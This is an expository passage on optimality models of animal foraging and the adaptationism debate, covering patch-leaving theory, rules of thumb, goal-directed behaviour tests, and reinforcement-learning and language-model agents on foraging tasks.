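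| Joules the animal needs | Robustness of staying | Robustness of moving | More robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Stay |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 300 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Move |

If both rates turn out to be 75 percent lower than expected, staying in the current patch still yields the 100 joules that the least demanding animal needs. Moving yields only 75, because travel uses the same amount of energy however poor the new patch is. An animal that needs little should therefore stay longer than the theorem predicts.

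Carmel and Ben-Haim compared this prediction with 26 studies, 24 of which were in Nonacs's survey of patch leaving. Animals stayed longer than the theorem predicts in 19 studies and about as long as it predicts in 4. The other 3 contradicted both models. Carmel and Ben-Haim concluded that most of the evidence favored robust satisficing.

The comparison is weaker than these counts suggest. How long an animal should overstay depends on how much food it needs, which Carmel and Ben-Haim could not measure. They argued that the animals were not under much pressure, partly because none died in the laboratory experiments. But some experimenters had kept their animals at 80 to 90 percent of normal weight, and those animals may have needed food urgently. Without a measured requirement, the model predicts that animals will overstay, but not by how long, and the explanations based on predators and imprecise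 timing also predict overstaying. The model also implies that well-fed animals should stay longer, as Kamil's blue jays did, but so does Nonacs's model.

Carmel and Ben-Haim also acknowledged that the animal in their model is still optimizing, since it trades energy against the reliability of getting enough. The model is therefore a good alternative to the claim that animals maximize energy per second, but not to optimality models in general.

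### Three kinds of adaptationism

Even if every test of a foraging model succeeded, it might not settle the dispute over adaptationism, because people use the word for different claims. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separated three:

- *Empirical adaptationism* is the claim that selection is so powerful, and faces so few constraints, that biologists can largely predict and explain the outcome of evolution from selection alone.
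- *Explanatory adaptationism* is the claim that the fit between organisms and their surroundings is the most important thing for evolutionary biology to explain, and that selection explains it.
- *Methodological adaptationism* is the claim that looking for adaptation and good design is the best way to study organisms.

A person can accept one of these views and reject another. Mayr, for example, held the methodological view without the empirical one. Someone could also believe that adaptation is rare but still the most interesting thing in biology.

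The three claims also need different evidence. Testing the empirical claim requires many studies of how well selection alone accounts for traits. Testing the methodological claim means comparing research strategies, and the best strategy for the field may be for different biologists to start from different hypotheses. Probably no experiment could test the explanatory claim, because it is about which questions matter most.

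### Orzack and Sober's test

In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, Orzack and Sober (1994) proposed a way to test the empirical claim. They distinguished three claims about a trait: that selection played some role in its evolution, that selection was an important cause, and that selection is a sufficient explanation and the trait is locally optimal. They defined adaptationism as the view that the third claim is true of most traits above the molecular level.

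To test whether selection alone can explain a single trait, a biologist compares a model that includes only selection with one that adds influences such as drift, mutation, or limits due to genetics and development. Selection is a sufficient explanation if the simpler model predicts the trait accurately and the added influences don't significantly improve the prediction.

Orzack and Sober required the model to match the observed numbers, because very different models can predict the same direction of change. They also required it to fit individuals, because an average can hide large errors. For example, Hamilton's formula predicts that when two *Nasonia* wasps lay equal numbers of eggs in one fly pupa, each should lay about 25 percent sons. If half the wasps in a population lay 10 percent sons and half lay 40 percent, the average is right, but no wasp is behaving optimally. When paired with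 a wasp that lays 25 percent sons, those that lay 10 percent lose about 9 percent of their fitness, and those that lay 40 percent lose about 5 percent.

This doesn't mean that all individuals must behave alike, since a model can predict a mixture of strategies, as it does for digger wasps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Orzack and Sober searched the literature extensively and found only four studies that met both requirements, two on digger wasps and two on *Nasonia*.

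Orzack's earlier work on *Nasonia* shows why the requirements matter. Werren had found that his formula for the second wasp to lay in a pupa predicted average sex ratios well. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (Potochnik 2008) describes experiments on two laboratory strains that Orzack published in 1986. The sex ratios differed significantly from the formula's predictions and varied a great deal.

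Orzack suggested a simpler mechanism. The second wasp may smell a chemical signal left by the first and respond by laying a larger share of sons, but without much precision. If the first wasp laid few eggs, the signal is weak, and the second may lay mostly daughters as if she were alone. Like Werren's formula, this model predicts a larger share of sons when the first brood is large, so a researcher who checked only the direction of the response could count the same result as support for either one.

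An experiment could test whether the second wasp follows Werren's formula or responds only to the first wasp's scent, by keeping the first brood the same and varying how many eggs the second wasp lays. Under the formula, the best percentage of sons falls steeply as the second clutch grows, while a wasp that responds only to the scent should keep the percentage the same.

But if the second wasp can smell the first brood but can't count it, a modeler could treat this as a constraint and calculate the best response to the scent. Other biologists have calculated optimal sex ratios for parents with limited information. The result of Orzack and Sober's test can therefore depend on whether the biologist counts such a limit as part of the selection-only model or as a separate influence.

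### Objections to the test

Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher objected in 1996 that an optimality model should not be used to test how important selection was, because that is a separate claim from local optimality. In the sickle-cell example, an optimality model would fail badly even though selection was the only force changing the population.

Godfrey-Smith pointed out that a model with more adjustable parts will usually fit the existing data better, even if the extra parts describe nothing real. If a biologist adds enough genetic details to the fuller model, it may fit better than the selection-only model by matching random variation. Part of the remedy is to test both models on data the biologist did not use to build them.

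The philosopher Mingjun Zhang doubts that the question of whether selection is most important always has an answer. Novick's *One Kind of Adaptationism* discusses one of Zhang's cases, in which a population consists of several partly isolated groups. Drift carries one group through a low-fitness stage that selection alone would have kept it from crossing. Selection then takes that group to a higher fitness peak, and migrants spread the new trait to the other groups. A selection-only model that includes the new trait correctly predicts that the trait will win, but the trait could not have won without drift.

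Zhang also thinks it is hard to combine the results for many traits into a verdict on adaptationism, because one model might explain why a trait beat the alternatives over a few hundred generations while another covers millions of years. It also isn't clear what a representative sample of traits would be. The sex ratio a fig wasp produces when she is alone in a fig and the one she produces when she shares it could count as one trait or two. Orzack and Sober wanted biologists to plan a large set of tests together, somewhat as geneticists had planned the Human Genome Project, but geneticists had a much clearer idea of what they were counting.

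Novick concludes more broadly that every kind of adaptationism depends on the explanatory kind. The question "Why did this trait evolve?" can mean "Why did it evolve instead of the other available variants?", which a selection-only model may answer completely. It can also mean "Why were those the available variants?", and the answer to that may lie in development or drift. A biologist who says without qualification that selection explains the trait has treated the first question as the one that matters.

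Novick argues that without that judgment, the claim becomes modest enough for adaptationism's opponents to accept. Likewise, looking for adaptation first may be the best way to find adaptations, but it is the best way to study evolution in general only if adaptation is what biologists most need to understand. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd would instead start by asking which factors account for a trait, without assuming that selection comes first.

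Novick is right that an explanation can be sufficient only for a particular question. But that doesn't make the empirical claim too weak to be called adaptationism, because it still rules out an important rival, the view that drift usually determines which variants prevail. A biologist who thinks that development determines which variants arise could still accept that selection usually favors the best of them. Biologists can also argue about the claim without agreeing on which questions matter most.

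For predicting behavior, the question about available variants is often the relevant one, since an ecologist may only want to know which of several behaviors will spread. Someone who has to predict the outcome before knowing which variants will arise must answer the other question. The phage experiment required this kind of prediction, and the calculated optimum was a poor predictor of what evolved.

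### Using the models without adaptationism

Potochnik argues that much of this dispute concerns a use of optimality models that biologists seldom intend. In what she calls the *strong use*, the biologist claims that the model includes every important influence on the trait. In the *weak use*, the biologist claims only that the model correctly represents selection's role. When biologists know little about a trait, they also use models in a still weaker way, to explore how selection might have shaped it.

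Biologists can test the weak use by checking the model's parts, because it doesn't require the animal to be at the optimum. Male dung flies gather at cowpats to wait for females. In 1970, Parker found that the males' waiting times followed an exponential distribution, in which many males leave early and a few stay very long. He then measured how often females arrived at pats of different ages and how long it took males to find a new pat. These measurements confirmed that males who waited for different lengths of time had equal opportunities to mate.

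The weak use still requires a realistic strategy set. In Potochnik's example, kangaroos might do better by running on two legs, but hopping is a local optimum because the first evolutionary changes toward running would make them move worse. A model in which running is optimal might describe the advantages of each gait correctly and still be useless for predicting how kangaroos will evolve.

A failed model can also be informative. Orzack thought that Hamilton's theory gave insight into the selection acting on *Nasonia* even though the wasps did not match the predicted numbers. The mismatches showed him what else he had to explain, which led to his idea about the chemical signal.

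This fairly describes what most behavioral ecologists do, but it makes the models easier to protect from failed predictions. When a prediction is wrong, a biologist can say that the model described selection correctly and that something else interfered. Potochnik accepts that a very large discrepancy counts as a failure, but there is no general rule for how large it has to be. The more error a biologist allows, the more the case for the model depends on separate measurements like Parker's. And many successes of this kind would support only the claim that selection often plays some role, which hardly anyone denies.

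### Why related species are not independent evidence

Biologists often test a prediction by comparing many species. This can make the evidence look much stronger than it is, because related species may have inherited a trait from the same ancestor.

Suppose the prediction is that island birds lay fewer eggs than mainland birds, and that ten island species lay small clutches while ten mainland species lay large ones. If each species had evolved independently and had an even chance of matching the prediction, all 20 would match about one time in a million. But if the island species descend from one ancestor and the mainland species from another, the pattern may come from a single change in clutch size, which had an even chance of matching the prediction.

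In 1985, the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed a way to deal with this, called *independent contrasts*. It uses the differences between related lineages, which arose after the lineages split. In this invented example, species A and B are each other's closest relatives, and so are C and D:

| Species | Food supply | Eggs per clutch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 7 |
| D | 10 | 7 |

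If we treat the four species as separate pieces of evidence, the correlation between food supply and clutch size is 0.95. But B has more food than A and lays the same number of eggs, and the same is true of D compared with C. Only the difference between the two pairs supports the idea that more food leads to larger clutches, and many other things could have changed when those lineages split. Felsenstein's full method also adjusts each difference for how long the lineages have been evolving separately.

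Biologists can also use a family tree to test the order of events. If a trait evolved in response to some condition, it should not have appeared long before that condition did. The result is only as reliable as the tree and the assumptions about how traits change along it.

Biologists disagree about how much inheritance from a common ancestor weakens the case for selection. All ten island species may still lay small clutches because selection removes every mutation that makes the clutches larger. In that case, each species provides some evidence about selection today. But researchers have to show this separately, for example by adding eggs to nests in several of the species, because the species would also resemble their ancestor if they had not had time to change.

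The same problem affects the evidence from pollinating fig wasps, which all descend from a common ancestor. If that ancestor already laid most of its sons first, a single evolutionary change could explain why many species produce a larger share of sons in shared figs. The better evidence for Hamilton's theory is that female-biased broods also occur in other insects and mites whose brothers compete for mates, a way of life that evolved separately in those groups.

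## What fitting behavior shows about an animal's motives

When an optimality model predicts an animal's behavior well, biologists can say that the animal acts as if it were maximizing something, such as the energy it gains per second. The model's success doesn't show that the animal wants energy or calculates a rate. A reflex, a habit and a plan can all produce the same behavior in the animal's normal surroundings.

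Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) note that fitness must be the ultimate currency of an animal's decisions, but that biologists often assume something more immediate guides its behavior. To predict what the animal will do somewhere new, biologists need to know what guides it. A *motivation* is an internal state that steers behavior toward some outcomes and would also do so in new situations. An animal without a motivation to find food might still feed very efficiently if its responses suit the places where it feeds.

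### Rules of thumb for leaving a patch

An animal may be able to follow the marginal value theorem fairly well without knowing its rate of gain in the patch or the average for the habitat. A *rule of thumb* is a simple decision procedure that approximates optimal behavior under usual conditions. Biologists have studied several for leaving patches:

- Under a *fixed-time rule*, the animal leaves after a set time in the patch.
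- Under a *fixed-number rule*, it leaves after catching a set number of items.
- Under a *giving-up-time rule*, it leaves after a set time without a catch.

The best rule depends on how the food is spread among patches. If every patch starts with nearly the same amount, each catch means that less is left, so the animal should leave after a fixed number of catches. If the items are scattered among patches at random, the number caught doesn't indicate how many remain, so the animal should leave after a fixed time. If some patches are much richer than others, a catch suggests that the patch is rich, so the animal should stay longer after each one. A giving-up-time rule has roughly this effect, because each catch restarts the wait before leaving.

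Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd (2008), in *Patch leaving in humans*, calculated how well two of these rules would do in a computer game about fishing in ponds. This table gives the catch rate under each rule as a percentage of the best possible rate, with the time limit set as well as it could be for each kind of pond:

| How the fish are spread among ponds | Fixed time | Giving-up time |
|---|---|---|
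| Almost evenly | 95 | 88 |
| At random | 100 | 96 |
| In clumps | 90 | 97 |

In the evenly stocked ponds, the best policy is almost exactly a fixed-number rule. But a player who kept to that policy in clumped ponds would get only 41 percent of the best possible rate, because they could wait a very long time in a pond with few fish. A player who instead used the giving-up time that suits even ponds would still get 97 percent.

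The parasitic wasp *Venturia canescens* seems to use something like a giving-up time. She lays her eggs in caterpillars, and the biologist Jeff Waage proposed in 1979 that their scent makes her turn back at the edge of a patch. This tendency fades as she searches and recovers somewhat each time she lays an egg. When it becomes too weak to turn her around, she leaves. She will therefore stay longer where there are more caterpillars, even if she has no information about other patches.

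Some animals can change their rule for when to leave a food patch. In a 1984 experiment by Ron Ydenberg, great tits left after a fixed number of rewards when food came at regular intervals, and after a fixed time without food when the intervals were random. But Kamil and Yoerg (1985), in *The effects of prey depletion on the patch choice of foraging blue jays*, did not find that jays changed their rule to suit the way prey was distributed.

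Hutchinson and colleagues also had 100 people play the fishing game for 45 minutes and paid them for each fish. Ninety-six of them stayed too long on average. In evenly stocked ponds, a typical visit lasted 168 seconds, but the best average was 100 seconds. Players caught fish at 72 to 86 percent of the best possible rate, so they would have done better with either rule in the table.

The players stayed about 19 seconds longer for each fish they caught, no matter how the fish were distributed. Counting fish could explain this pattern, and a giving-up-time rule would produce it too. When Hutchinson and colleagues compared the possible cues statistically, the time since the last catch and the wait before that catch both helped predict when a player would leave. The number of fish caught did not, even though it was on the screen and the players had no clock.

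These players presumably wanted to catch as many fish as they could, since they were paid for them. They fell well short because they relied on cues that were only roughly right. So an animal's performance, good or poor, doesn't show whether it has a goal.

### Blue jays that are patient in only one task

In a common laboratory test of patience, an animal chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015) cites experiments in which rats chose the larger reward only 20 percent of the time and pigeons only 3 percent, although it would have given them three times as much food. This is puzzling because animals that feed in patches usually do stay longer in one patch of food when the next is farther away.

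In 2001, Stephens and Anderson gave blue jays both kinds of problem, with matching amounts of food and delays. In the choice task, a jay waited for a trial to begin, then chose between two food pellets after a short delay and four after a long one. In the patch task, it waited for a patch to appear, entered it and got two pellets after the short delay. It could then leave, which began the next wait, or stay for two more pellets. Staying gave it four pellets in the same time as choosing the long delay in the choice task.

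The wait between trials was 30, 60 or 90 seconds, the short delay was 5 or 50 seconds, and the long delay was 60 or 90 seconds. *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity* (Stevens and Stephens, 2010) reports that jays in the patch task generally chose whichever option gave them more food in the long run, and strongly preferred it when the difference was large. In the choice task, they responded only weakly to this difference and took the smaller reward more often under almost all conditions. *Optimal Short-Sighted Rules* (Bourgeois-Gironde, 2012) reports that when the short delay was 5 seconds, longer waits between trials made the jays choose four pellets more often in the patch task, as they should to get the most food, but less often in the choice task.

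Stephens and Anderson suggested that the jays used the same shortsighted rule in both tasks, choosing the option that gave the most food per second until the next reward arrived. This table shows how the rule works, in pellets per minute, when the short delay is 5 seconds and the long one is 60.

| | 30 seconds between trials | 90 seconds between trials |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate from two pellets per trial | 3.4 | 1.3 |
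| Long-run rate from four pellets per trial | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Choice task: rate until two pellets arrive | 24 | 24 |
| Choice task: rate until four pellets arrive | 4 | 4 |
| Patch task: rate until the next reward after leaving | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Patch task: rate until the next reward after staying | 2.2 | 2.2 |

With 90 seconds between trials, a jay that always takes four pellets gets 27 percent more food in the long run than one that always takes two. In the choice task, a jay using the shortsighted rule still takes two, because the rule doesn't count the 90 seconds that come after the food. In the patch task, a jay that leaves has to wait through the 90 seconds before it eats again, so the rule counts them and favors staying, which is the better choice. With 30 seconds between trials, leaving is the better choice, and the rule favors it.

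The rule always gives the right answer in this patch task. Suppose a jay that always leaves gets *B*₁ pellets every *T* seconds, and staying gives it *B*₂ more pellets in another *t* seconds. Then

(*B*₁ + *B*₂) / (*T* + *t*) > *B*₁ / *T* exactly when *B*₂ / *t* > *B*₁ / *T*.

The left-hand inequality compares long-run rates, and the right-hand one compares the rates until the next reward. They are equivalent because the long-run rate from staying is a weighted average of *B*₁/*T* and *B*₂/*t*.

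Stevens and Stephens argue that selection may have favored shortsighted rules because choices in nature are more often like the patch task. A shortsighted rule could do better than calculating long-run rates, since animals judge short times more accurately. They can tell 3 seconds from 5 more easily than 11 seconds from 13, although the difference is the same.

However, Stephens and McLinn directly tested the idea that jays use one rule for both tasks, and concluded in *Choice and context* (2003) that their results did not support it. In one version of their patch task, a jay that had just received four pellets could either stay for two more soon or leave and get four after 60 seconds. The amounts and delays were the same as in the choice task, so a jay using the shortsighted rule should have chosen the same way in both. Instead, the jays were much more patient in the patch task.

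Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024), in *Pigeons' (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*, gave six pigeons similar problems, with access to grain as the reward. The pigeons were impatient in the choice task and usually stayed for the larger total in the original patch task. But in the version where leaving led to the larger reward, they stayed for the smaller one, even when both rewards were 60 seconds away and leaving would have given them twice as much grain. Their apparent patience in the original patch task was probably just a tendency to stay. Such a tendency can't fully explain the jays' behavior, because they left when leaving gave them more food.

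People show a smaller difference between the tasks. When Carter and colleagues used the same delays with rewards of 25 and 50 cents, people's choices followed the long-run rate in both tasks, but somewhat more closely in the patch task. Unnatural tasks may not fully explain animals' impatience. *Measuring self-control in a wild songbird using a spatial discounting task* describes wild toutouwai, a kind of New Zealand robin, choosing between nearby food and better food farther away. Some birds remained impulsive throughout, although the task resembled natural foraging.

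Nobody has yet found one rule that explains all these results. Someone who saw only the patch task might have concluded that jays aim to get as much food as possible in the long run, and would then have wrongly expected them to wait for the four pellets in the choice task.

### When cues stop being reliable

Herring gull chicks get food by pecking at a parent's bill, which has a red spot near the tip. Around 1950, Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found that chicks pecked about a quarter more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. The rod is a *supernormal stimulus*, an artificial object that triggers a response more strongly than the natural object does. Selection could favor chicks that preferred a parent's bill to the other things in a nest, but it could not act against a preference for banded rods, because no chick's ancestors had encountered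 one.

The chicks in the experiment lost little by pecking at a rod, but in an *evolutionary trap*, a once reliable cue leads an animal to harm its own fitness. Mayflies, for example, have to lay their eggs in water, which they find by looking for horizontally polarized light. This is light that vibrates mostly from side to side, as light reflected off a pond tends to do. György Kriska, Gábor Horváth and Sándor Andrikovics reported in 1998 that mayflies near a Hungarian stream were laying their eggs on dry asphalt roads, where the eggs die. Their measurements showed that dark, smooth asphalt polarizes light strongly enough to resemble water.

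In 2010, Horváth and colleagues found that solar panels can attract insects more than water does. The panels polarized the light they reflected almost completely, compared with about 30 to 70 percent for water, and mayflies tried to lay eggs on them more often than on water. White borders between a panel's cells made the panel 10 to 26 times less attractive to insects. The borders don't affect whether an egg can survive on the panel, so the insects must have been responding to the light.

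A mistake like this doesn't rule out a goal. An insect that wanted to put her eggs in water, but could recognize water only by its polarized light, would also fly to the road. Mayflies still lay their eggs after landing on dry asphalt, which is more revealing than their flying there. Either they can't detect that the surface is dry, or detecting it doesn't stop them.

### Adaptation-executers and flexible animals

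The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in 1992 that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers." On their view, an animal inherits mechanisms that helped its ancestors reproduce, and it uses them whether or not they still help. For example, the liking for sugar that once led people to ripe fruit now leads them to soft drinks.

They also argued that selection would not produce a general desire for fitness. An animal can't observe how many descendants a choice will eventually give it, so it can't learn from the result. And the behavior that increases fitness depends on an animal's species, sex, age and circumstances. A young male deer that wanted only to maximize his fitness would still have to work out whether to fight, feed or hide. Selection can instead give him fear, hunger and a response to rivals, each of which depends on things he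 can detect.

Pinyon jays provide some support for this view. Stevens and colleagues (2016), in *Domain specificity of intertemporal choice*, found no correlation between how much individual jays stored and how patient they were in a laboratory task, even though storing seeds for later seems to require patience. Experimentally increasing the amount they stored did not make them more patient either. Whatever keeps a jay from eating a seed it could store doesn't seem to affect its other decisions about food.

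The opposing view gives more weight to flexibility. An animal that lives for years in a changing environment will meet problems its ancestors never faced, and it would need an enormous number of separate rules to handle them. A few general goals, such as food, safety and mates, could serve it better if it can learn how to reach them. A rat, for example, can learn to press a lever for food, although rats did not evolve with levers. Such general goals would track fitness fairly closely even though an animal has no concept of fitness.

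Eurasian jays adjust their patience in a way that fits this view. *Waiting for a better possibility* reports that they would give up their second-favorite food and wait between 20 and 320 seconds for their favorite. Birds tested with different alternatives waited longer when the immediate food was only their third favorite. When the better food was visible but always out of reach, the jays ate what was available, according to the University of Cambridge's *Just like humans, more intelligent jays have greater self-control*. A fixed tendency to wait would not explain these choices, though the jays could have learned separately what to do in each case.

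The two views are closer than they sound, since a flexible animal that pursues food is still using a mechanism that selection produced. Neither requires the animal to want fitness itself, and people who use contraception clearly often want other things more. The views still differ on how general an animal's goals are, which could vary between a jay and a mayfly, or between two decisions by the same jay.

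### The behavioral gambit

Tim Fawcett, Steven Hamblin and Luc-Alain Giraldeau argued in 2013 that optimality models usually rely on a second assumption besides the phenotypic gambit (the assumption that genetics won't keep selection from producing the best behavior). This second assumption, the *behavioral gambit*, is that an animal's psychological mechanisms, such as the way it learns, won't keep it from behaving optimally in the situation under study.

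Fawcett and colleagues pointed out that this is sometimes wrong, and proposed that biologists ask which mechanism selection would favor instead of which behavior is best in each situation. A mechanism's success depends on its average results over all the situations in which the animal uses it, so it can spread even if it works badly in some of them.

In the fishing game, for example, suppose an animal can't tell even ponds from clumped ones, so it must use one rule everywhere. The best policy for even ponds achieves 100 percent of the best possible rate there but only 41 percent in clumped ponds. The giving-up time that suits even ponds achieves 88 percent in even ponds and 97 percent in clumped ones. If the animal spends more than about a sixth of its time among clumped ponds, it will catch more fish overall by using the giving-up time. A biologist studying it only in even ponds would see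 it catch 12 percent less than it could and might wrongly conclude that selection had failed.

Biologists can also explain away a failed prediction by appealing to mechanisms, because they can nearly always imagine a rule that would produce the observed behavior. As with a new currency, they need separate evidence for the rule or a new prediction to test.

### Telling a goal from a rule

One way to test whether an animal is pursuing an outcome is to make the outcome less valuable and see whether the animal's behavior changes. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food while a second kind arrived whether they pressed or not. They then made some rats ill after they ate the food they had earned, and others ill after they ate the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed it less.

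The lever produced no food in this final test, so the rats could not have learned from pressing it that the food was no longer worth pressing for. They must have connected the lever with a particular food and taken account of how much they now wanted that food. If past rewards had only strengthened a habit of pressing, both groups should have pressed about equally.

Adams reported in 1982 that the amount of training can change the result. After 100 rewarded presses, rats pressed less if researchers had made the food unpleasant, but after 500 they kept pressing. A goal-directed action had apparently become a habit, and nobody could have seen this from the pressing alone while the food was still attractive. It is unclear how far this applies to people. Five experiments that Sanne de Wit and colleagues described in 2018 failed to produce the same change.

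Researchers can also block an animal's usual route. In 1946, Edward Tolman and colleagues trained rats to reach food by an indirect path, then closed it and opened 18 others leading in different directions. About 36 percent of the rats chose the path that led almost directly to where the food had been, compared with the 6 percent expected by chance. This suggests that they had learned the food's location and not just a series of turns. But a lamp near the food had been visible throughout, so the rats might have headed for the light. Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success.

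Another test is to interrupt a routine and see whether the animal skips the steps it no longer needs. In the nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow, leave it at the entrance and go inside to inspect. While she was inside, he moved the cricket a short distance away. She came out, dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and repeated this about forty times as he kept moving it. Fabre also found other wasps of the same kind that pulled the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. People mention these less often than the first wasp, which they often cite as proof that insects follow rigid rules.

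Failing one of these tests is weaker evidence than passing it, because the animal may not have noticed the change or may be unable to find another way. Passing doesn't show which feature of the outcome the animal wants. A hungry rat that presses a lever for sugar water could want the energy or the sweetness, which nearly always go together in nature. Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby separated them in 1950 by using saccharin, which is sweet but provides no energy, and found that hungry rats would still learn a task to get it.

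## Artificial agents trained on the patch-leaving problem

Two groups of researchers have trained artificial *agents* (programs that choose actions based on what they observe) on the patch-leaving problem and compared their behavior with the predictions of the marginal value theorem. Unlike biologists studying animals, these researchers knew exactly what the training had rewarded.

### Twelve agents and two patches

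In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to train 12 agents in a simulated 3D world with two patches. Each step inside a patch earned an agent reward, but the reward shrank by about 1 percent per step. When the agent entered one patch, the other returned to its full value. Patches darkened from white to black as they ran down, so an agent could see how much reward was left.

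The distance between patches varied from 5 to 12 meters during training. After 120 million steps, Wispinski and colleagues tested each agent at 6, 8, 10 and 12 meters. The agents stayed about 10 steps longer for each extra meter between patches, much as great tits stay longer when travel takes more time. Like most animals, they also overstayed, leaving 15.8 steps later than the theorem predicts. Their stays averaged 122 steps.

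That figure may understate the error. The theorem predicts when to leave from the habitat's average rate of reward, which Wispinski and colleagues calculated from what each agent actually earned. An agent that wastes time earns less, which lowers the average and makes the predicted departure later. For the agents' average trip of 58 steps, the best possible stay works out to about 91 steps, so the error may have been closer to 30 steps than to 16.

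### Why discounting lengthens the best stay

The theorem treats a reward as equally valuable whenever it comes. Reinforcement learning usually *discounts* later rewards, multiplying each one by a number slightly below 1, the *discount factor* γ, for every step of delay. If *r*₀ is the reward on the present step, *r*₁ the reward on the next and so on, training favors behavior with a high value of

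*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

This is a different currency from reward per step. To see how it changes the best time to leave, let *L* be the discounted total of everything the agent would get if it left now. If it stays one more step and then leaves, it gets the patch's current reward, *r*, and delays everything else by a step, for a total of *r* + γ*L*. Staying is better when that is more than *L*, or equivalently when

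*r* > (1 − γ)*L*.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the rewards that follow a departure, with the most weight on the earliest. The earliest rewards are zero because the agent is still traveling. Heavier discounting gives those zeros more weight and lowers the average, so the agent should let the patch run down further before it leaves.

This table shows the effect for patches like those in the experiment and a trip of 60 steps. The discount factors are only examples.

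| Discount factor | Present value of a reward 100 steps away | Best stay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 100% | 93 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 95 |
| 0.995 | 61% | 105 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 121 |

Wispinski and colleagues trained three agents at each of four discount rates. Agents trained to give more weight to the future came closer to the theorem, as this reasoning predicts. When the researchers recalculated the optimum to allow for each agent's discounting, the average gap shrank from 15.8 steps to 0.9, with a standard error of 2.8. On average, then, the agents had seemed to overstay because the researchers first compared them with an optimum that ignored discounting.

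A biologist could also account for an animal's overstaying by adding discounting to the model, but would usually have to estimate the discount rate from the animal's choices. Here the researchers set the discount rates before training, so they couldn't adjust them afterward to fit the agents' behavior.

The corrected objective predicted the agents' average stay well, but not how much their stay changed with distance. By that objective, they stayed too long at 6 and 8 meters and left too early at 12. Like the genetically varied rats described earlier, they adjusted too little to travel time.

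Discounting doesn't always push behavior in one direction. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) describe an agent at a fork. The left path gives a reward of 10 immediately, while the right path gives 0 on the first step, 50 on the second and −50 on the third. With a discount factor of γ, the right path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. An agent that discounts very heavily should go left because the 50 comes too late, and one that barely discounts should go left because the later loss nearly cancels the gain. Predicting an agent's choice therefore requires knowing how heavily it discounts.

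Developers may also want to train with a discount even when they care only about the total reward. In another experiment, Samiei and colleagues had agents collect 40 rewards scattered around two points on a grid, and tried ten discount factors, including no discounting. Agents collected the most with a factor of 0.938 (looking roughly 16 steps ahead) when the rewards were tightly clustered, and 0.969 (roughly 32 steps) when they were more spread out. Training can therefore increase a different quantity from the one developers use to judge the result.

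### Agents with and without a world model

In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) tested three learning methods on a 2D version of the two-patch problem. DreamerV2 learns a *world model*, which predicts the observation and reward that will follow each action. During training, the agent practices on 15-step sequences imagined with this model. The other two, PPO and R2D2, learn from the results of real actions without a world model.

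DreamerV2's behavior came close to the theorem's prediction. In at least three of the four maps, the predicted stay fell within the middle half of the agent's stays, and the agent tended to stay slightly too long. PPO's stays were far from the prediction in all four maps. It stayed longest, on average, when the patches were closest together, when it should have left soonest. It also wandered between patches, while DreamerV2 took fairly direct routes. R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task, so Fonseca and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

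Fonseca and colleagues compared the agents with the marginal value theorem, which does not discount future rewards. This matters little because trips between patches took only 3 to 9 steps. At DreamerV2's discount factor of 0.995, discounting lengthens the optimal stay in a patch by about two steps at most. They list no discount factor for PPO, but even 0.99 would add only about four steps.

They concluded that the ability to anticipate, rather than reward maximization alone, leads to efficient patch leaving. The experiment is too small to establish this. They trained agents three times with each method and kept the policy with the highest score in any one episode. They then tested each chosen policy 25 times on each map, but these repeated tests measure how consistently one policy behaves, not the results a method usually produces.

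Besides the world model, the methods differed in their learning rates and in how they reused past experience, and the researchers didn't tune the settings of any of them. R2D2's complete failure may mean that its settings were unsuitable, and PPO's settings may have been unsuitable too.

Other results suggest that an agent can do well without a world model. Wispinski and colleagues' agents had none, and their average stay was close to the discounted optimum. They trained for 80 times as many steps as Fonseca and colleagues' agents, so a world model might speed up learning without being necessary. *The Animal-AI Environment* compares agents on a large set of tests modeled on animal experiments. A standard PPO agent did about as badly as a random agent, and a successor of DreamerV2 did better. But the two best agents were customized versions of PPO with specially designed training programs,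 and one had trained for fewer steps than the DreamerV2 successor.

An agent can also match the theorem without prediction. Zalabak (2026) points out that the theorem's rule compares expected and experienced rewards without considering the structure of the environment, so it involves no planning. Fonseca and colleagues' patches also darkened as they ran down, so an agent could do well by leaving at a certain shade, or at a darker one when the other patch was far away. When the researchers decoded DreamerV2's imagined sequences, they could see the patch darken. The agent had therefore learned how patches change, but this doesn't show that it used that knowledge to decide when to leave. A better test would be to train many copies of the same agent with and without the predictive part, keeping everything else equal.

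PPO and DreamerV2 were trained with the same reward on the same maps but learned very different policies. Whether the world model or some other setting caused the difference, nobody could have predicted both policies from the reward alone.

### Language models on foraging tasks

In recent foraging studies with language models, researchers have usually described the task in words to an already trained model. The model's behavior then depends on what it learned during that earlier training and on how the researchers present the task.

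Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, gave copies of the language model Llama-3.3-70B a task much like the vole's. On each trial, a player picked one of nine locations, and those with more reward carried a higher risk of predator attack. Playing alone, the copies chose somewhat safer locations than 764 people had, and the predator caught them on 24 percent of trials, compared with 33 percent for the people. The copies and the people earned about the same amount per trial.

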